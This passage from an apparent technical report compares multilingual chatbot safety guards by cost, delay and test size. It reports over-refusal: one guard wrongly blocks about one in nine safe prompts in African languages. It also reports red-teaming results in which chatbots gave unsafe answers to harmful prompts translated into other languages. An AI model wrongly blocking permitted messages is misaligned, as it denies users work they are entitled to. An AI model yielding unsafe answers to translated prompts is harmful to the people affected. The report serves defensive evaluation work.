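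Gemini blocked no safe prompts in the African languages across 823 judgements, so an operator could reasonably treat a block as a sign of harm. Treating Claude Fable 5's blocks the same way would wrongly flag about one in nine safe prompts in those languages. Sending the messages it blocks to another guard would avoid this.

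## What each approach costs and how much delay it adds

Translate-then-classify costs money for every message, so the total cost grows with traffic. Training data and native speakers' work cost money for each language, regardless of how many messages arrive in it. Developers have to pay for both again as slang and threats change. Sabadin and colleagues recommend refreshing test sets on a schedule, because the words people use to express harmful behaviour change faster than the behaviour does.

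### Translation prices

The large cloud companies charge for translation by the character. The figures below come from Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* and AWS's *Amazon Translate pricing*, both as of August 2026, and from a price Microsoft listed in July 2025.

| Service | Price per million characters |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud, standard model | $20 |
| Google Cloud, language model | $10 for the original plus $10 for the translation |
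| Google Cloud, custom model | $80, falling to $30 at high volume |
| AWS, standard | $15 |
| AWS, customised | $60 |
| Microsoft, standard | $10 |

Google Cloud and AWS both negotiate discounts above a billion characters a month.

Ordinary translators can handle harmful text badly, so X-Guard retrained its translator. Training a custom translator on Google Cloud costs at most $300, but each character it translates then costs up to four times the standard price.

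General-purpose language models can also translate, and their prices vary widely. In a pilot for *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, translating 1,000 test items into Thai cost $0.21 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, $4.20 with GPT-5-mini and $6.51 with GPT-4o. The cheapest model failed the format checks most often, on 16% of items.

Providers of these models charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and the same text takes more tokens in many non-Latin scripts. The same applies when an operator uses a general-purpose model as the guard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on chatbot filters, estimates this cost by multiplying the number of tokens each filter reads and writes by the list price, and compares the result with the cost of the chatbot's own answer. An operator who did this only for English would underestimate the bill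 in many other languages.

### Measured delays

For texts of up to 100 characters, Microsoft's translator typically responds within 150 to 300 milliseconds and takes at most 15 seconds. Guards can be much faster. *RealGuard* (2026) compares guards that label a message immediately with GuardReasoner, which reasons before labelling. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) presents a small classifier that, like LionGuard 2, works on embeddings. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) includes general-purpose models that reason before they answer.

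| System | Delay per message |
|---|---|
| RealGuard, 1 billion parameters | 27 ms |
| RealGuard, 8 billion | 57 ms |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | 792 ms |
| Reflex-Guard (logistic regression), median | 41 ms |
| Reflex-Guard (logistic regression), slowest 1% | 326 ms or more |
| Prompted reasoning models | Up to 8.6 seconds |

Translation plus an 8-billion-parameter guard would take roughly 207 to 357 ms, about four to six times as long as the guard alone. A guard that reasons before classifying is slower than either. The studies used different hardware and prompts, so small differences between their timings mean little.

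The most accurate translators may also be the slowest. GPT-4o was the translator in most of the best pipelines that Bell and colleagues tested, and in the Thai pilot it took a median of 2.4 seconds per item. GPT-5-mini took 10.9 seconds because most of its output was reasoning. The pilot's items were often longer than a chat message, so translating live chat would usually take less time, but probably still more than with a dedicated translator.

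The average delay doesn't show how long the slowest messages take. With Reflex-Guard's delays, a service handling a million messages a day would hold up 10,000 of them for about a third of a second or more. A translator adds another source of slow responses.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares many guards on the same prompts. The company worked in partnership with NVIDIA, which developed several of the guards, but says it did the analysis independently. It sent one request at a time, mostly to guards running on very recent NVIDIA chips, so delays are likely to be longer on a busy service with older chips. The test sets do not compare languages.

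### CREST's claim of tenfold speed

Bansal and Mishra conclude that CREST is more than ten times faster than large guards, but they report no measured times. The claim is plausible because CREST needs much less computation. About 256 million of CREST-Large's 560 million parameters only store the numbers that represent each token, and the rest do roughly one twenty-fifth of the arithmetic of an 8-billion-parameter guard.

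Delay does not fall in proportion to size, however. The 8-billion-parameter RealGuard took only twice as long as the 1-billion-parameter version. CREST would have to answer in under 6 ms to be ten times faster than the 8-billion-parameter RealGuard, but 79 ms would be enough to be ten times faster than GuardReasoner. Whether CREST is ten times faster than a large guard therefore depends on which one it is compared with. CREST also reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so a long message would need several passes.

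### Screening an answer as it streams

An operator can often hide the delay of an input guard by running it while the chatbot prepares its answer. If the chatbot takes 500 ms to produce its first word, a 357 ms check adds no visible delay. The operator still pays for whatever the chatbot generates before the guard blocks the answer.

The delay from an output guard is harder to hide, because most chatbots display an answer while they are still writing it. Artificial Analysis points out that the application may have to hold text back until the guard has checked it. A guard that reads the original language can check the text every few words, but a translator usually needs the whole sentence. In Turkish, for example, the verb normally comes last and carries the negation, so half a sentence may not show whether the chatbot is telling someone to take a drug or not to take it.

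If a chatbot writes 50 tokens a second, a 25-token first sentence takes half a second to write. Translating and classifying it takes another 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, so the user waits 0.7 to 0.9 seconds for the first words. Later sentences cause less visible delay because the software can check one while the chatbot writes the next.

Translating each sentence separately can lose context, such as who "they" refers to. The operator could instead retranslate the answer so far at every check, but this raises the cost. For a 1,000-character answer checked every 100 characters, the translator would process 100 + 200 + … + 1,000 = 5,500 characters, 5.5 times as many as if it translated the full answer once.

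### One million messages a day in ten languages

A hypothetical service shows how these costs compare. It already has an English guard and receives one million non-English messages a day, split evenly among ten languages.

Native speakers' pay and hours are the least certain inputs to a cost estimate. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) calls human red-teaming of every model in every language prohibitively expensive but gives no figures. Pay also varies widely between countries.

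| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Message length | 100 characters | AWS's example of a chat application |
| Text to translate | Users' messages only | Assumption |
| Translation price | $15 per million characters | AWS's list price |
| Guard's speed | 57 ms per message, one at a time | RealGuard |
| Peak traffic | Three times the average | Assumption |
| Rent for one graphics processor (GPU) | $3 an hour | Assumption |
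| Training examples per language | 30,000 | CREST |
| Length of a training example | 500 characters | Assumption |
| Computing time for training | 200 GPU-hours per round | Assumption |
| Training rounds | Two a year | Assumption |
| Engineer's time for the multilingual guard | $100,000 a year | Assumption |
| Native speakers' work | 600 hours a year per language at $30 an hour | Assumption |

**Translation.** The service translates 36.5 billion characters a year, which costs $547,500. The same volume would cost $365,000 at Microsoft's price and $730,000 at Google Cloud's standard price, before any volume discount.

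Training a multilingual guard costs $105,700, of which $100,000 is the engineer's salary. The other $5,700 covers two rounds of training. Each round costs $2,250 for translating 150 million characters of training data and $600 for computing time.

The service receives about 12 messages a second on average and 35 at peak. One GPU can classify about 17 or 18 a second, so running a guard takes two GPUs plus a spare, which cost about $79,000 a year. This cost is the same whether the guard reads translations or the original messages. Including the GPUs, the multilingual guard costs about $185,000 a year to train and run, compared with $626,000 for translation and an English guard.

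**Native red-teaming.** The 600 hours cover two rounds in which ten people each spend 20 hours looking for failures, plus 200 hours of labelling, enough for three people to each label 2,000 prompts or answers at two minutes apiece. The 600 hours cost $18,000 per language, or $180,000 for all ten. The service still needs a guard, so it would pay this in addition to the cost of one of the other two approaches.

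### What changes the ranking

The number of messages can reverse the order completely. The table leaves out the cost of running the guard, which both methods share.

| Yearly cost | Translation | Training a multilingual guard | Native red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million messages a day, 10 languages | $547,500 | $105,700 | $180,000 |
| 100,000 messages a day, 10 languages | $54,750 | $105,700 | $180,000 |
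| 1 million messages a day, 50 languages | $547,500 | $128,500 | $900,000 |

Translation costs less than training a guard when traffic is below about 193,000 messages a day. At one million messages a day, the translation price would have to fall to $2.90 per million characters, about 80% below AWS's list price, for the two to cost the same.

Adding languages mainly raises the cost of native-speaker red-teaming. That cost also depends on local pay: at $10 an hour, red-teaming in ten languages would cost $60,000, less than training the guard. Training data for 50 languages costs little more than for ten because machine translation is cheap, and a guard like CREST may not need data in every language.

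Other choices can change the translation bill by more than the difference between providers. Also translating answers, at an average of 1,000 characters each, would add $5.5 million a year. Google Cloud's custom model would cost about $2.1 million for users' messages alone, even with its published volume discounts. Translating only the languages in which translation improves accuracy would reduce the bill, to $164,250 if only three of the ten languages qualified.

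The service could avoid per-character charges by running an open translation model itself. If each translation took 300 ms, it would need 11 GPUs at peak plus a spare, costing about $315,000 a year. Processing eight messages at once could reduce this to about $79,000, if a batch took no longer than a single message. That would be cheaper than training the multilingual guard only if maintaining the translator took much less than the $100,000 of engineering time assumed for the guard.

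A slow guard can cost more than translation. If each GPU handled one message at a time at GuardReasoner's speed, the service would need 28 GPUs and a spare, which would cost about $762,000 a year. Batching would reduce that cost too. An operator who wants written explanations could save money by generating them only for flagged messages.

These figures exclude the cost of mistakes. A cheap guard that wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages would flag up to 50,000 a day in this example, and reviewers would need many hours to handle appeals even if users contested only a small share. Translation is also poor value, however cheap, if it loses too much of the harmful meaning.

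### How many test cases an operator needs

Operators need tests in each language to find out whether any of this spending worked. Sabadin and colleagues calculated how many cases those tests need when a guard's normal error rate is 10%. About 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language whose error rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 per language. These numbers are roughly the same whether the test covers five, ten or twenty languages.

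Smaller tests can show a language gap where none exists. Suppose a guard has a true error rate of 10% in every language. By chance, some measured rates will be above 10% and others below, so one language will look best and another worst. Sabadin and colleagues simulated the expected difference between the best and worst measured rates.

| Cases per language | 5 languages | 10 languages | 20 languages |
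|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 points | 9.2 points | 11.1 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points | 6.5 points | 7.9 points |
| 400 | 3.5 points | 4.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 800 | 2.5 points | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

A simple formula gives nearly the same results:

expected gap ≈ c × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the error rate, n is the number of cases per language, and c depends on the number of languages and is about 3.08 for ten. With 100 cases per language and an error rate of 10%, the square root is 0.03, so the expected gap is about 9.2 points. Halving the gap takes four times as many cases.

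The usual way to estimate a margin of error, the bootstrap, repeatedly resamples the test cases, but it does not solve this problem. When Sabadin and colleagues tried it on ten languages with a true gap of 10 points, the 95% intervals contained that gap only 64% to 76% of the time. When the true gap was zero, the intervals never contained it, because the worst error rate minus the best can't be negative.

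They recommend instead shuffling the results among the languages many times to show how large a gap chance alone would produce. An operator can then compare the observed gap with that figure. If many cases share a template or author, the operator has to shuffle them as a group, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

### The price of a large enough test

An operator needs the full number of cases for each error rate it wants to compare. In each language, that means 200 harmful cases to measure missed harm and 200 harmless ones to measure over-flagging. If a native speaker takes five minutes to write a case and three others take a minute each to label it, each case costs $4 at $30 an hour.

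| Shortfall to detect | Cases in ten languages | Native-written | Machine-translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 4,000 | $16,000 | $17 |
| 5 points | 16,000 | $64,000 | $67 |

The last column is based on GPT-5-mini's cost in the Thai pilot, $4.20 per 1,000 items. Reporting results separately for native and Latin script would double the number of cases needed, and reporting them separately for ten categories of harm would require ten times as many harmful cases. Harmless cases may be cheaper in practice, because an operator can have people label ordinary messages instead of writing new ones.

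The projected price of machine translation leaves out repairs and checking. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* projected a cost of $97 for its full collection of 2,113 items in 11 languages. But 978 of the 6,820 translations in two of its seven datasets failed and had to be redone, some of them several times. Automatic checks on the collection also found that 1.2% of the items examined were still in English. The researchers planned for bilingual speakers to check 165 translations, but this had not been finished by October 2026.

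Even with these extra costs, a machine-translated test is far cheaper than a native-written one.

### A safety audit on one laptop

A rough check can require little hardware or time. In Gaikwad's audit from September 2026, the translator, the Llama chatbot and the guard that labelled its answers all ran on one laptop with 24 GB of memory. Testing 100 prompts in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog took about two hours.

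The results leave out 25 copyright prompts because they tested ability rather than safety. The chatbot would reproduce song lyrics in English but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. On the remaining 75 prompts, all the unsafe answers were in the five languages other than English, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

The audit can't be used to rank those five languages. Their rates of unsafe answers ranged from 6.7% to 10.7%, a gap of 4 points. Even if all five had the same true rate, the formula gives an expected gap of about 8 points with 75 prompts per language. An operator who hired native speakers only for the languages with the highest rates would be choosing more or less at random.

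The choice of judge may matter more than whether people or machines translate the prompts. Singhania and colleagues tested human and machine translations of the same harmful prompts on chatbots. The share that produced unsafe answers differed by less than 5 percentage points, and Bengali showed the clearest effect. But Llama Guard 3 found only a fifth to a quarter as many successful attacks as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and manual review suggested it had missed many. Gaikwad's audit used the smallest Llama Guard 3, so it may have undercounted unsafe answers.

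In a similar audit of a guard, the operator could compare the guard's labels with those of the English originals, so no judge would be needed. Any label that translation made incorrect would introduce an error into the audit. An 8-billion-parameter guard running at RealGuard's speed would take about four minutes to classify 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in each of ten languages. Native speakers could then check the apparent failures and write the local cases that a translated test leaves out.
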